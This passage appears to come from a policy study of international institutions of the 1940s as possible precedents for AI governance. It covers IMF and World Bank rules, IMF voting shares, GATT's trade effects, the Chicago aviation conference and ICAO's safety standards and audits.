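The World Bank caused less trouble. Members would pay in 20% of their subscriptions, and the Bank could call on the other 80% only to meet its own debts. That 80% served as a guarantee to private investors, so the Bank could borrow from them cheaply. The delegates limited its total lending to roughly the size of its capital and told it to lend mainly for specific projects.

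Once members had ratified the agreements, the Americans stopped making concessions. At the first meeting of the two boards, in Savannah in March 1946, they placed both institutions in Washington, although Keynes wanted them in New York to keep them further from American politicians. They also gave the Fund full-time directors who would represent governments, while Keynes had wanted international civil servants to run it.

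### The rules on exchange rates and borrowing

The *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* (1945) required each member to declare a par value, an official price for its currency in gold or US dollars, and to keep market rates within 1% of it. The United States promised to sell other governments gold at $35 an ounce, so most members fixed their currencies to the dollar.

A government could propose a new par value only to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium", a term the Articles did not define. If a currency began at $1.00, the government could lower it to 90 cents after consulting the Fund, and the Fund could not object. Between 90 and 80 cents the Fund could object, but it had to answer within 72 hours if asked. Below 80 cents it could take longer to answer. The Fund could not reject a necessary change because it disliked the member's social or political policies, a protection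 that mattered to Britain. A government that went ahead despite an objection lost the right to borrow, and the Fund could eventually expel it.

A member with a quota of $100 million normally paid the Fund $25 million in gold and $75 million in its own currency. It could then use more of its own currency to buy up to $25 million of foreign currency a year, until the Fund held $200 million of the member's currency. This allowed it to buy $125 million over five years, but the first $25 million only replaced the gold it had paid in.

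The scarce-currency clause was the main pressure left on countries in surplus. If demand for dollars threatened to exhaust the Fund's supply, the Fund had to declare the dollar scarce and ration it. Members could then legally discriminate against American goods by restricting their purchases in dollars. The Fund never used the clause, even in the late 1940s when nearly every country was short of dollars, because it lent so little that its supply did not run out.

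Members could also keep their wartime controls on foreign payments during a transition period. The Fund would report on these controls after three years and consult members that still had them after five, but members had no deadline for ending them. Governments could therefore join before they obeyed the main rules, and most did not obey them for years.

### Washington and London ratify, and Moscow does not

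The US government treated the Articles as an international agreement rather than a treaty, so it needed simple majorities in both chambers instead of a two-thirds vote in the Senate. In the summer of 1945 the House voted 345 to 18 in favour and the Senate 61 to 16. New York bankers had opposed the Fund, and Senator Robert Taft called lending to unstable countries "pouring money down a rat hole". The Treasury replied with a national speaking tour that presented the Fund as a defence against another world war. Mikesell, who gave many of the speeches, later described them as litanies of unrealistic promises.

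The British and American governments also described the agreement differently at home. Keynes told the House of Lords that the system was the exact opposite of a gold standard, while White assured Congress that it was compatible with a modern one. Parliament accepted the Fund in December 1945 largely because an American loan of $3.75 billion came with it. In return, Britain promised to make sterling convertible within a year of the loan taking effect, so that foreigners could exchange their sterling earnings for dollars.

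The Soviet delegates bargained hard at Bretton Woods. One American official described them as "struggling between the firing squad on the one hand and the English language". They won an IMF quota of $1.2 billion, the third largest, and a clause allowing a member to change its currency's par value freely if this did not affect other members' transactions. The clause suited a state that controlled all its own trade. The delegates signed the conference's final act, but their government did not join by the end of 1945, the deadline for founding members.

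Moscow never gave a reason for not joining the Fund, as far as Mikesell knew. He thought the Soviet government feared that officials who worked with Western colleagues would become disloyal. It also treated its gold reserves as a military secret, and the Articles required members to report them. The Soviet economy did little trade at market prices, so the Fund could work without Moscow, unlike the Security Council or Baruch's atomic authority. Russia joined in 1992.

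White had wanted close relations with Moscow and was accused of spying for it. Mikesell did not believe the accusation, but Soviet cables that the US government released in 1995, a year after his memoir, persuaded most historians that White had passed information to Moscow. The Fund's rules show no obvious Soviet influence and favoured the United States at nearly every point.

### From the sterling crisis to the end of gold convertibility

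Britain kept its promise and made sterling convertible on 15 July 1947. Holders of sterling rushed to exchange it for dollars, and the government suspended convertibility on 20 August. By then it had spent most of a loan it had expected to last for years. Other governments concluded that they should not hurry to make their own currencies convertible.

The Fund had little control over exchange rates either. In January 1948 France devalued in a way the Fund had rejected, and the Fund barred France from borrowing until 1954. In September 1949 Britain devalued by about 30%, from $4.03 to $2.80. The Fund was entitled to take longer to consider a change that large, but it agreed after about a day's notice.

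Europe recovered with money from outside the Fund and the World Bank. The United States gave about $13 billion in Marshall aid between 1948 and 1952, and the Fund decided that countries receiving it should borrow dollars from the Fund only in exceptional cases. Edwin Truman puts the Fund's total lending from 1948 to 1956 at $1.24 billion. The World Bank was also far too small to finance reconstruction, and it soon turned to poorer countries.

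In 1950 western European governments set up the European Payments Union, which offset their debts to one another and gave automatic credit to those in deficit. This was a regional version of what Keynes had wanted. The Fund could have managed the union but declined under pressure from the US Treasury. At the end of 1958 ten European countries made their currencies convertible for foreigners, and the Bretton Woods system began to work roughly as its founders had planned.

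In 1959, the economist Robert Triffin described a problem with the Bretton Woods monetary system. As trade grew, governments wanted larger reserves. There was too little new gold, so they held dollars, which the United States had promised to exchange for gold on demand.

| End of year | Short-term dollar claims held abroad | US gold stock | Gold behind each dollar of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | $11.9 billion | $20.6 billion | $1.73 |
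| 1960 | $17.4 billion | $17.8 billion | $1.02 |
| 1970, if claims grew by 5% a year and no gold left | $28.3 billion | $17.8 billion | $0.63 |

If the United States kept supplying dollars, its promise to exchange them for gold would become less believable every year, until foreigners rushed to claim the gold. If it stopped, other countries would run short of reserves and try to earn them from one another by devaluing or cutting spending. They could not all succeed, and the attempt might cause a slump. The American gold stock did fall, to $10.9 billion by the end of 1968.

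Governments spent the 1960s trying to repair the monetary system. They sold gold together to hold down its market price, central banks lent one another currencies, and ten rich countries promised the Fund extra money in case the United States needed to borrow. In 1969 IMF members agreed to create special drawing rights, a reserve asset that the Fund issues to its members and that was partly inspired by bancor. None of these measures put effective pressure on countries with surpluses to adjust.

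On 15 August 1971 President Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold. Edwin Truman argues that the United States was not forced to do so then. Nixon wanted to stimulate the economy before the 1972 election, which would have weakened the dollar further. Private money was also moving so fast that foreign central banks might have had to buy billions of dollars a day to hold their exchange rates. The economic historian Michael Bordo gives more weight to American inflation after 1965 than to Triffin's arithmetic. They seem right about the timing. A more careful American policy would probably have delayed the break by some years, but dollar claims would still have outgrown the gold reserves.

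That December, governments agreed on new fixed exchange rates, which lasted fifteen months. In 1978 the IMF's members amended its Articles to let each country choose its own exchange-rate arrangement, as the main countries had already been doing for five years.

### Who controls the IMF

The Fund found new borrowers after its main rule ended. It lent to Britain in 1976, to Latin America after the debt crisis of 1982, to East Asia in 1997 and to several eurozone countries from 2010. Mikesell says the Fund and the Bank "had too much money to fail". Governments could enlarge the Fund with little political difficulty, because a member that pays in more receives an equal claim on the Fund, which counts as part of the member's reserves.

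The Fund uses weighted voting. Under the original Articles, each member had 250 basic votes plus one for every $100,000 of its quota, so the United States, with a quota of $2.75 billion, had 27,750. If all 44 countries had joined with their planned quotas, totalling $8.8 billion, there would have been 99,000 votes, and the American share would have been 28%. Without the Soviet Union's 12,250 votes, it would have been 32%.

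The most important decisions, such as changing quotas, originally needed 80% of the votes. As the American share fell towards 20%, members raised the threshold to 85%, in amendments that took effect in 1969 and 1978. Any member or group with more than 15% can now block these decisions. *The Global Democratic Deficit* (Druschke and Nievas, 2026) puts the American share at 16.5%, so the United States can block them alone. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* gives 17.43%, but this appears to be the American share of quotas, which is higher than its share of votes because basic votes slightly favour small members.

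Japan and China have the next largest shares, with about 6% of the votes each. Germany, France, Britain and Italy can block a decision together, with about 16.4%, while Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa fall just short, with about 14.2%. Most other decisions, including loans, need only a simple majority, so the United States cannot veto a loan alone. At the World Bank, the United States can likewise block changes to the charter but not a loan. It had 16.05% of the votes in the Bank's main lending arm in April 2026, according to the World Bank's *United States*.

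A high threshold also makes it harder for the largest member to get its own way. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites Dennis Leech, who found, using a voting-power index like those applied to the Security Council, that the United States has far more power than its share of votes suggests. But he also found that this power falls steeply as the required majority rises, because more groups of other members can block what it wants.

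Druschke and Nievas make the broadest recent case against this system, using data on more than 60 international organisations. High-income countries hold about 70% of IMF votes. A vote costs the poorest fifth of countries about 26 times as much, as a share of national income, as it costs the richest fifth. About 67% of IMF lending has gone to countries closely aligned with the G7 group of rich democracies, while about 20% of UN funds have gone to countries closely aligned with the Security Council's permanent members.

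The usual defence is that those who provide the money should control it, since otherwise they would provide less. The cost figures also look worse than they are, because a quota payment remains the member's asset. The lending figures are more troubling, but Druschke and Nievas caution that the pattern may not be causal. Countries with many ties to the G7 may also borrow more from foreign investors, and so have more of the crises the Fund deals with. The underrepresentation of some large economies is harder to defend on any principle. China has 6% of the votes, about a third of its share of world output, so its share is too low even if votes should follow economic weight.

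The current formula would correct part of this. It gives 50% of the weight to GDP, 30% to openness to trade and finance, 15% to the variability of trade and capital flows and 5% to reserves, then slightly narrows the gaps between members. But members do not have to follow it, and any change in quotas needs 85% of the votes. A reform agreed in 2010 to move about six percentage points of quota to emerging economies did not take effect until January 2016 because the US Congress delayed approving it. The latest completed review, in December 2023, raised every quota by 50%, so the shares did not change. Members asked the Fund's board to suggest, by June 2025, how the shares might be realigned. They also gave sub-Saharan Africa a third seat on the board, without increasing its votes.

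### Are the lending conditions too harsh?

Keynes had also wanted members to be able to borrow up to their limits without conditions, while White wanted the Fund to be able to refuse. The Articles were ambiguous, but White's view prevailed because the United States controlled the money. From 1952 the Fund increasingly lent under standby arrangements, which release money as long as the borrower keeps to agreed policies.

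Joseph Stiglitz, a former chief economist of the World Bank, argued in *Globalization and Its Discontents* (2002) that the Fund made the Asian crisis worse by demanding high interest rates and budget cuts in economies that were already shrinking. Kenneth Rogoff, then the Fund's chief economist, replied that governments come to the Fund when nobody else will lend to them, and would have to cut their budgets even more without its loans.

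Rogoff's point makes the effect of IMF programmes hard to measure, since countries that borrow would probably have grown slowly anyway. Adam Przeworski and James Vreeland tried to allow for this in 2000 and still found that programmes reduced growth. In 2014, Muhammet Bas and Randall Stone used a different model of which countries borrow and found that programmes increased growth. Because the result depends so much on the method, neither side should be confident about the average effect.

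The Fund has conceded some points. In 2013 its chief economist, Olivier Blanchard, found with Daniel Leigh that forecasters had underestimated how much budget cuts would reduce output in Europe early in the eurozone crisis. In a 2019 review of its programmes, the Fund judged about three quarters of them at least partly successful, but admitted that its growth forecasts had often been too optimistic. Since 2009 it has also moved closer to what Keynes wanted by offering credit lines with no continuing conditions, but only to countries whose policies it already approves of, which are the ones that need them least.

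### The trade organisation that never opened

The Fund was supposed to deal with currencies and an International Trade Organization with tariffs. Fifty-three states signed the trade organization's charter in Havana in March 1948. The charter covered employment, foreign investment, commodity agreements and business cartels as well as trade, and would have given each member one vote.

That breadth helped defeat the charter in the United States. Protectionists disliked its limits on tariffs, while business groups that favoured free trade complained that it gave other governments too many exceptions and American investors too little protection. The founders of the UN and NATO had brought leading senators into the drafting, but the trade charter had no comparable Republican sponsor. Truman sent it to Congress in 1949, and a House committee held hearings the next year, but neither chamber voted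 on it. In December 1950 the administration announced that it would not submit the charter again. Most other governments had been waiting for the United States to act, so the organisation was never created.

Governments already had a substitute in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). In 1947, while still negotiating the charter, 23 of them had agreed in Geneva to cut tariffs on thousands of goods and had written GATT to protect those cuts until the organisation opened. They applied it provisionally from January 1948. Truman could accept it without another vote because Congress had already given him powers to negotiate tariffs. Members could also keep existing laws that conflicted with parts of it. GATT may be the most useful precedent of the 1940s for supporters of an AI agreement who doubt that the Senate would ratify one.

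The GATT had no formal organisation and borrowed its secretariat from the commission preparing for the International Trade Organization, which never opened. Its members still held eight rounds of negotiations, and average tariffs in the main industrial countries fell from roughly 22% in 1947 to below 5% by the end of the century. The GATT's informality also caused its weaknesses. A government that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it. Members largely left farming outside the rules, and from the 1960s they restricted trade in textiles under separate agreements. The World Trade Organization replaced the provisional arrangement in 1995 and made the adoption of rulings almost automatic, but its appeals body stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

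Andrew Rose started a long argument in 2004 by asking whether the GATT and the WTO had increased trade. He used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them and other features such as a common language. Across 175 countries and about fifty years, pairs of members traded around 4% less than the model predicted, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

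Arvind Subramanian and Shang-Jin Wei replied in 2007 that Rose had averaged together members that had cut their tariffs and members that had not. The GATT required little of developing countries and did little to open trade in some products. When they separated these cases, and allowed for each country's trade barriers with all its partners, they estimated that membership had raised world imports by about 120%, with nearly all of the increase coming from industrial countries. Michael Tomz, Judith Goldstein and Douglas Rivers added that Rose had counted many colonies and newly independent states as outsiders, although they had rights and duties under the agreement. After reclassifying them, they too found that the GATT had increased trade.

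The critics have the better argument, because there is little reason to expect an effect from joining an agreement that requires nothing. The 120% figure deserves more caution, because industrial countries were also growing richer, forming the European Community and cutting transport costs in these decades, and no model can completely separate the effects of those changes from the effects of the tariff cuts.

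## The Chicago Conference: agreement on air safety, none on air trade

In November 1944, four months after Bretton Woods, delegates from 52 states met in Chicago to write rules for civil aviation. They agreed on nearly all the technical questions and very few of the commercial ones. Ten years earlier, many people in Europe had wanted far more than technical rules, because they feared the aeroplane more than any other technology.

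### Plans for an international air force

Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament in November 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". In the same speech he spoke favourably of abolishing all air forces and putting civil aviation under international control. *World police for world peace* (Holman, 2009) explains that many people in Britain expected a "knock-out blow", in which bombers would attack cities without warning and force a government to surrender within days or weeks. A ban on military aircraft would not have removed this danger, because a government could load bombs onto its airliners.

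The reformers therefore wanted to control both kinds of aircraft. *Technological Internationalism* (Zaidi 2021) describes their plans, which multiplied around the Geneva disarmament conference of 1932. Governments would keep only light aircraft and give their bombers and large airliners to the League of Nations, which would run its own air force and airline.

Some of the plans were very detailed. In 1934 Philip Noel Baker, a British internationalist, proposed a League force of 1,000 fighters, which he thought would cost a fifth of what European governments were spending on their air forces. Its bases would be in small countries, so that no powerful government could seize them. A committee whose secretary was the editor Jonathan Griffin designed a company called World Airways, which would own all aircraft and airports and take no more than a tenth of its staff from any one country. It would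 sell shares to the public through post offices and would not insure its property against war, so ordinary investors would lose money if war broke out.

France and Spain submitted similar plans at Geneva, and in February 1933 Britain proposed to abolish military aviation and control civil aviation. The American delegate replied that his country's geographical position made such control neither feasible nor desirable, according to the Taranaki Daily News' *Regulation of Aviation* (1933).

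The plans failed mainly because governments would not let the League decide when its air force should fight. J. M. Spaight, a lawyer at the British Air Ministry, pointed out that two weaker schemes had already failed in the 1920s. Supporters also disagreed about whether the force should only shoot down attackers or also bomb the aggressor's territory. By 1937, Germany and Italy clearly would not join. L. E. O. Charlton, a former RAF officer who strongly supported the idea, calculated that the force would now need about 3,000 aircraft. A year later he wrote that Britain had to rearm. In 1941, George Orwell complained that calling for world control of the air was useless when none of the five great military powers "would think of submitting to such a thing".

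The idea survived in Article 45 of the UN Charter, which requires members to keep air force units ready for joint action, but that article depended on Article 43 agreements that no state ever signed. After Hiroshima, the same circles turned to atomic energy. Zaidi argues in *Technological Internationalism and World Order* that their earlier thinking about bombers laid the foundation for the plans to internationalise it.

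### The rules before 1944

The Paris Convention of 1919 gave every state absolute sovereignty over the air above its territory, so foreign aircraft needed permission even to fly across it, as CAPA's *Aviation returns to the 1930s* explains. It also contained technical rules and set up a permanent commission to revise them. But the United States never ratified the convention, and Germany and the Soviet Union never joined.

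The United States and Latin American governments wrote their own convention in Havana in 1928. It dealt with commercial flying but set no common technical standards and created no permanent body to develop them. An aircraft flying from Europe to the Americas therefore passed from one legal system to another. In practice, under both conventions, airlines still had to win landing rights one country at a time.

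Governments made this harder by wanting their own airlines to fly everywhere while restricting foreign airlines at home, as the American Historical Association pointed out at the time. Juan Trippe, the head of Pan American Airways, wrote in 1942 that the United States should seek landing rights "without offering them".

### The five freedoms of the air

The negotiators at Chicago divided the right to fly abroad into five "freedoms". Suppose an American airline flies from New York to Cairo, refuelling at Shannon in Ireland, stopping in London and then crossing France.

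| Freedom | What it allows | On this route |
|---|---|---|
| First | Flying across a country without landing | Crossing France |
| Second | Landing for fuel or repairs, with no passengers getting on or off | Refuelling at Shannon |
| Third | Setting down passengers from the airline's own country | New York passengers get off in London |
| Fourth | Picking up passengers for the airline's own country | London passengers board for New York |
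| Fifth | Carrying passengers between two foreign countries | London passengers board for Cairo |

The delegates fought hardest over the fifth freedom. If 50 people board in New York and 30 get off in London, an airline without this freedom has to fly on to Cairo with 30 empty seats. The fifth freedom lets it sell those seats to passengers boarding in London, who might otherwise have flown with a British airline. According to the American Historical Association, long routes before the war often lost money without the fifth freedom, and governments had to subsidise them.

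### What each government wanted

The United States wanted airlines to exercise all five freedoms with almost no limit on the number of flights. It had built the Allies' transport aircraft during the war while Britain concentrated on fighters and bombers, so American airlines would be ready first. Adolf Berle, who led the American delegation, accepted an international body with real powers over technical standards but only an advisory role in commerce. According to *McVey to Bruce*, he had told Australian officials that Congress and the public opposed submitting American interests to such a body.

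Lord Swinton, the British minister for civil aviation, explained his government's plan to the House of Lords in January 1945 (Hansard, 1945). Britain would grant the first four freedoms on agreed routes if an international authority enforced limits on fares, the number of flights and each country's share of them. Governments would negotiate the fifth freedom separately. Swinton noted that the Americans rejected this kind of control abroad but practised it at home, where no airline could open a route without a federal licence.

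Each country's share of the flights would depend on how many passengers boarded there. Swinton called this the fairest test, and it also suited Britain. Most people who fly from New York to London later board in London to go home, so Britain would have received about half the flights between the two countries, however few aircraft it had.

Australia and New Zealand went further. In January 1944 they had agreed to support an international authority that would own and operate all aircraft on the main international routes, while each country kept control of its domestic services. Their agreement, published as DFAT's *Australian* (1944), also proposed a fallback network owned and run by the governments of the British Commonwealth. The Americans firmly opposed international ownership. The Southland Times' *Control of Civil Aviation* (1944), a New Zealand editorial, called the proposals idealistic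 but pointed out that they came from countries weak in air power.

Zaidi's chapter *Wings for Peace* (2021) argues that British plans for a strong international body were also meant to hold back American airlines, and that American support for free skies suited the United States because it had the most aircraft. These interests help to explain why neither side persuaded the other, though both may have believed their own arguments.

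### The Soviet absence

The Soviet delegates got as far as Canada and then turned back. Moscow's official reason was that Switzerland, Portugal and Spain, which it called hostile, had been invited, according to the Greymouth Evening Star's *Civil Aviation* (1944). The Soviet government probably also did not want to discuss opening its airspace to foreign aircraft.

The Soviet Union's absence did little damage to ICAO at first, because few foreign airlines flew over Soviet territory. From the 1950s, Western airlines flew to Moscow under separate deals between governments. By the time the Soviet Union joined ICAO in November 1970, its airline, Aeroflot, was flying to western Europe and New York, which gave the country much more reason to want a say in the rules.

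### Deadlock and a way out

From 12 November the Americans, British and Canadians negotiated in private. Canada, which had drafted its own convention that spring, acted as mediator. The British offered to drop their proposal for a regulatory authority if the treaty itself limited flights, but they and the Americans could not agree on fifth-freedom traffic.

Roosevelt and Churchill then took over the negotiations by telegram. On 22 November Churchill complained that someone had introduced new proposals after the delegations reached agreement on the 17th. If the Americans could not stand by that agreement, he wanted to settle the common ground and adjourn the rest, according to a summary by the Churchill Archives Centre (1944). Roosevelt warned him that Congress "will not be in a generous mood" about wartime aid if Britain blocked a deal, but Churchill did not give way.

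Some Americans also seem to have doubted their own position. W. R. Hodgson, an Australian delegate, reported that most of Berle's delegation thought it a mistake to reject an authority with regulatory powers (Hodgson (1944), in *Hodgson to Evatt*). Australia wanted such an authority, so he may have overestimated how many of the Americans agreed with him.

Much as Churchill had suggested, the conference put the points everyone accepted into the main treaty and let governments choose whether to sign two further agreements on the freedoms.

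| Text | What it covers | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Convention on International Civil Aviation | Sovereignty, technical standards and a permanent organisation | 193 members today |
| Transit Agreement | The first two freedoms | More than 130 members today, but not Russia, China or Canada |
| Transport Agreement | All five freedoms | The United States gave notice of withdrawal in 1946; about a dozen members remain |

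The Convention confirms that each state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over its airspace, and Article 6 forbids scheduled international flights without the permission of the state concerned. The Transit Agreement gives that permission in advance for overflight and refuelling. Roosevelt had made a similar distinction in 1943, when he told Stalin that Soviet aircraft crossing America should be able to refuel but not take on passengers (Berle (1944), in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State (Berle)*).

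While the leaders argued, ten technical subcommittees drafted 188 pages of rules on subjects such as radio, airworthiness, air traffic control and pilots' licences. ICAO later based its standards on these drafts. The whole agreement nearly failed the day before the conference was due to close, when India did not win a seat on the interim council and Britain looked likely to withdraw its support. Norway offered India its seat, but Cuba then gave up its own instead.

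### The interim organisation

The Convention needed 26 ratifications and entered into force only in April 1947. The delegates had expected a delay, so they also signed the *Interim Agreement on International Civil Aviation* (1944), which created a provisional organisation "of a technical and advisory nature" for up to three years. The agreement took effect on 6 June 1945, and the organisation was working in Montreal by August. The American government accepted the Interim Agreement in February 1945 without asking the Senate, which did not approve the Convention until July 1946.

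The provisional organisation revised the draft standards and held regional meetings to plan airports, radio and weather services. In September 1946 it brought together governments with an interest in North Atlantic flights, and they agreed to maintain 13 weather stations at sea. Edward Warner, an American engineer, led the provisional organisation's council and stayed on as head of the council when ICAO took over. GATT, by contrast, did not get a permanent organisation until 1995.

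### The deal at Bermuda

Airlines still had no general right to carry passengers between countries. Before the British and American governments met in Bermuda in January 1946, Britain had offered American airlines a combined total of up to fourteen flights and 500 seats a week, provided that airlines from both countries agreed on fares. The State Department's Office of the Historian publishes the offer.

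At Bermuda, the Americans agreed to let airlines set North Atlantic fares through their new trade body, the International Air Transport Association, subject to review by the two governments. In return, Britain dropped its limits on the number of American flights and its opposition to the fifth freedom, according to TIME's *The Air Clears*. The agreement listed the cities that airlines could serve and let the governments review capacity later. President Truman defended the fare arrangement by saying that countries with depleted treasuries had a "genuine fear" of rate wars (Truman Library (1946)).

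Britain needed American aircraft and a post-war loan that Congress had yet to approve. The United States needed the airfields Britain controlled along many of the world's long routes. The two governments could trade these advantages directly, which had been much harder among the 52 at Chicago.

For the next fifteen to twenty years most non-communist countries used Bermuda as a model, although many later added confidential limits on capacity. Britain renounced the agreement in 1976 and negotiated a more restrictive one. Since 1992 the United States has signed "open skies" agreements, which remove nearly all limits on flights and fares, with more than 125 partners. It has therefore obtained much of what Roosevelt wanted, but about fifty years later and through separate agreements with each country.

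### What the separation gained and cost

Roosevelt died believing that the Chicago conference had failed. Swinton disagreed, and told the Lords that everyone would have called it a success if it had dealt only with air navigation. He was right about the technical work. Common signals help every airline without taking passengers from any, whereas a rule on routes or fares decides who gets the business. If governments had delayed the Convention until they agreed on trade, they would probably have waited decades, because three more attempts at a general commercial agreement had failed by 1947.

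Passengers paid higher fares because the conference failed to agree on air trade. For about thirty years airlines set international fares together, with their governments' approval. The economists Clifford Winston and Jia Yan estimated in 2015 that open skies agreements were saving travellers on American international routes at least $4 billion a year, which gives some idea of what the older restrictions had cost. Governments also usually reserve the routes they negotiate for airlines that their own citizens own and control. This has restricted mergers across borders and left the industry more fragmented, according to Flying's *Commercial Aviation Turns 80* (2024).

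These drawbacks seem acceptable in exchange for common safety rules, but the agreement also did not address the danger that had frightened Baldwin. Swinton warned the conference that a country with a large transport fleet could land troops from the air, as Germany had done in Holland in 1940 (Greymouth Evening Star). The Convention applies only to civil aircraft, and Article 89 leaves members free to act as they choose in wartime. ICAO's founders could agree on safety partly because they did not try to control bombers, so their success is better evidence that governments can work together to prevent accidents than that they can jointly control a weapon.

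## ICAO at work: making, auditing and enforcing safety standards

The governments that signed the Chicago Convention gave ICAO a quick way to write safety rules but almost no way to enforce them. ICAO cannot fine a state or ground an airline. Most governments still follow most of its rules, largely because other governments can ban airlines from countries that do not.

### How ICAO writes a standard

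ICAO calls its rules Standards and Recommended Practices, or SARPs. A state must follow a standard or tell ICAO that it does not, whereas a recommended practice is only advice. According to ICAO, there are now more than 12,000 SARPs. Most are in 19 annexes to the Convention, on subjects from pilots' licences to dangerous cargo. ICAO can change an annex without its members ratifying the change.

A new standard usually takes about two years. Panels of specialists from governments and industry draft it, often in response to an accident. The draft then goes to the Air Navigation Commission, which has 19 technically qualified members. As Uniting Aviation's *The making of a new ICAO Standard* explains, the commission asks governments and industry for comments, revises the text and recommends it to the Council. The Council consists of 36 states that the members elect every three years. It needs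 a two-thirds vote to adopt a standard, according to Poland's Civil Aviation Authority, so 24 governments can set a rule for all 193 members.

The other governments can still object. A standard fails if a majority of all members (now 97 governments) register disapproval, which has apparently never happened. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 48 to Annex 6, Part I* (2022), a letter to governments, gives a typical timetable. The Council adopted the amendment on 18 July 2022. States had until 18 November to disapprove and until 29 November to report that they would not comply, and the amendment applied from 29 December. If a government did not reply, ICAO assumed that it had no objection, whereas a reform at the UN or the IMF fails if enough governments do nothing.

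Governments accept this because Article 38 of the Convention lets them opt out. A state that does not follow a standard must notify ICAO, which is called filing a difference. The state may have a stricter rule, a different rule that achieves the same result, a weaker rule, or no rule at all. ICAO's letter therefore describes its standards as having "conditional binding force". The only exception is over the high seas, where no state is sovereign and ICAO's rules of the air bind every member.

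Article 33 discourages states from opting out of ICAO's standards. Each state must recognise the airworthiness certificates and crew licences issued by the country where an aircraft is registered, if that country's requirements meet ICAO's minimum standards. Without this rule, a Kenyan airliner might need a British certificate to land in London and a French one to land in Paris. A country whose requirements fall below the minimum loses the right to have its certificates and licences recognised by other states.

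Even a rule stricter than ICAO's can be awkward for a country to keep. In November 2006 ICAO raised the age limit for airline captains from 60 to 65. The United States filed a difference and kept its own limit at 60, but it had to admit foreign airlines with captains over 60. American pilots complained that foreigners could fly into American airports at an age when they themselves could not, and Congress raised the limit to 65 in December 2007.

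Article 38 relies on states to report their differences from ICAO standards, but many are poorly equipped to do so. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, which covers 2022 to 2024, found that only a little over 60% of audited states had an effective way of identifying and reporting differences. About 80% had trouble publishing the significant ones in the national handbook that foreign pilots use. A state that has filed no difference may therefore be complying, or may simply not have checked whether it is.

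### The tracking rules after flight MH370

On 8 March 2014, Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared on its way from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing with 239 people on board. Its transponder and automatic messages stopped within an hour of take-off, and searchers spent years looking for the wreckage in the southern Indian Ocean. ICAO responded with two rules, one for ordinary flight and one for aircraft in distress.

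| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2015 | Governments at an ICAO conference recommend that airliners report their position every 15 minutes |
| Late 2015 | The Council adopts the 15-minute standard |
| March 2016 | The Council adopts a standard for automatic reports every minute in distress, for aircraft built from January 2021 |
| 8 November 2018 | The 15-minute standard starts to apply |
| March 2020 | The Council postpones the distress standard to January 2023 |
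| July 2022 | The Council postpones it again, to new aircraft from January 2024, with installation due by January 2025 |
| December 2024 | ICAO reports that some manufacturers are still not ready |

The 15-minute standard covers large airliners over oceans where air traffic controllers do not already receive their positions that often, according to ICAO's *Global SAR Update* (2020). A jet flying at 900 km/h covers 225 km in 15 minutes. If it disappeared just before its next report, searchers would have to consider a circle of about 160,000 square kilometres. With a report every minute, the radius would be 15 km and the area about 700 square kilometres.

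Airlines could meet the 15-minute standard with technology they already had or were planning to buy, but it applied two years later than first planned because an advisory group wanted to give them more time, according to 50SKYSHADES's *ICAO Urges Delay in Compulsory Airliner Tracking*. A crew can switch off much of this tracking equipment, and on MH370 it had stopped working. The distress standard fits that case better because it requires the aircraft to transmit on its own. Aviation Today's *ICAO Makes Progress on Improving Global Flight Tracking* (2016) reported that the same package extended cockpit recordings to 25 hours and required a way to recover flight data promptly.

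The distress standard is also the one that has been delayed. In its 2022 letter, ICAO attributed the delays to regulators not publishing detailed requirements for the new equipment in time, and then to the pandemic disrupting testing and supplies. The manufacturers and airlines asking for the delay reported that up to 1,050 aircraft built without the system were awaiting delivery, and estimated that applying the rule to aircraft like these would cost between $175 million and $262 million.

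The last postponement was still too short. ICAO's *Status of Contracting States' Implementation of Standards* (2024) reported that some governments were exempting their airlines because manufacturers could not deliver certified equipment by January 2025. ICAO reminded those governments to file differences. In July 2025 the Dominican Republic asked for a new transition period. Its paper *Technical Limitations for the Implementation* (2025) explained that countries that had adopted the rule promptly now had to issue exemptions one by one, because they depended on the countries that certify aircraft designs. ICAO had agreed on both rules within two years of the accident, but more than eleven years after the accident many new airliners still lacked the equipment that would have helped most in finding MH370.

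### What the audits measure

For its first fifty years, ICAO did not systematically check whether members followed its standards. It began voluntary audits in the mid-1990s, after a rise in the number of accidents, and made them mandatory in 1999. At first it kept most results confidential. In 2006 governments agreed that ICAO would start publishing them in 2008 and would name any state that refused. Anyone can now look up a country's score online.

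The auditors examine a country's regulator, not its airlines. They work from a list of questions, which numbered 790 in the period to 2024. A country's score is the percentage of applicable questions that it answers satisfactorily. The average rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024 among the 159 countries that ICAO tracked, and reached 69% in 2025.

| Average score | World, 2014 | World, 2024 | Europe and North Atlantic, 2024 | West and Central Africa, 2024 |
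|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation laws | 74% | 78% | 85% | 83% |
| Qualified staff | 49% | 63% | 67% | 61% |
| Inspections and monitoring | 59% | 63% | 77% | 48% |
| Fixing the problems found | 55% | 57% | 70% | 36% |

Governments find passing laws much easier than enforcing them. West and Central African states score almost the same as European states on their laws, but about half as much on fixing problems. Money is a large part of the reason. According to ICAO's audit report, 45% of states could not recruit and keep enough qualified staff, partly because airlines pay more.

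ICAO takes the results of repeat audits as evidence that audits improve oversight. Scores rose in 50 cases, by about 21 points on average, but fell in 39, by about 15. The overall improvement is modest, and some states might have improved anyway. Six members, including Somalia and Yemen, have never had an audit.

A high score also does not mean that flying in a country is safe. Nigeria's score rose from 70.12% in 2023 to 91.45% in April 2026 (LogistAfrica, *Nigeria*). New Zealand scored 70.05% in 2025, lower than in its previous audit (Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand, 2026). Yet Arnold Barnett of MIT, who has compiled figures on airline deaths for decades, puts New Zealand in the safest of three groups of countries and Nigeria in the most dangerous. The audits are a better measure of whether a regulator has the right procedures than of how likely its airlines are to crash.

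### How other governments enforce the rules

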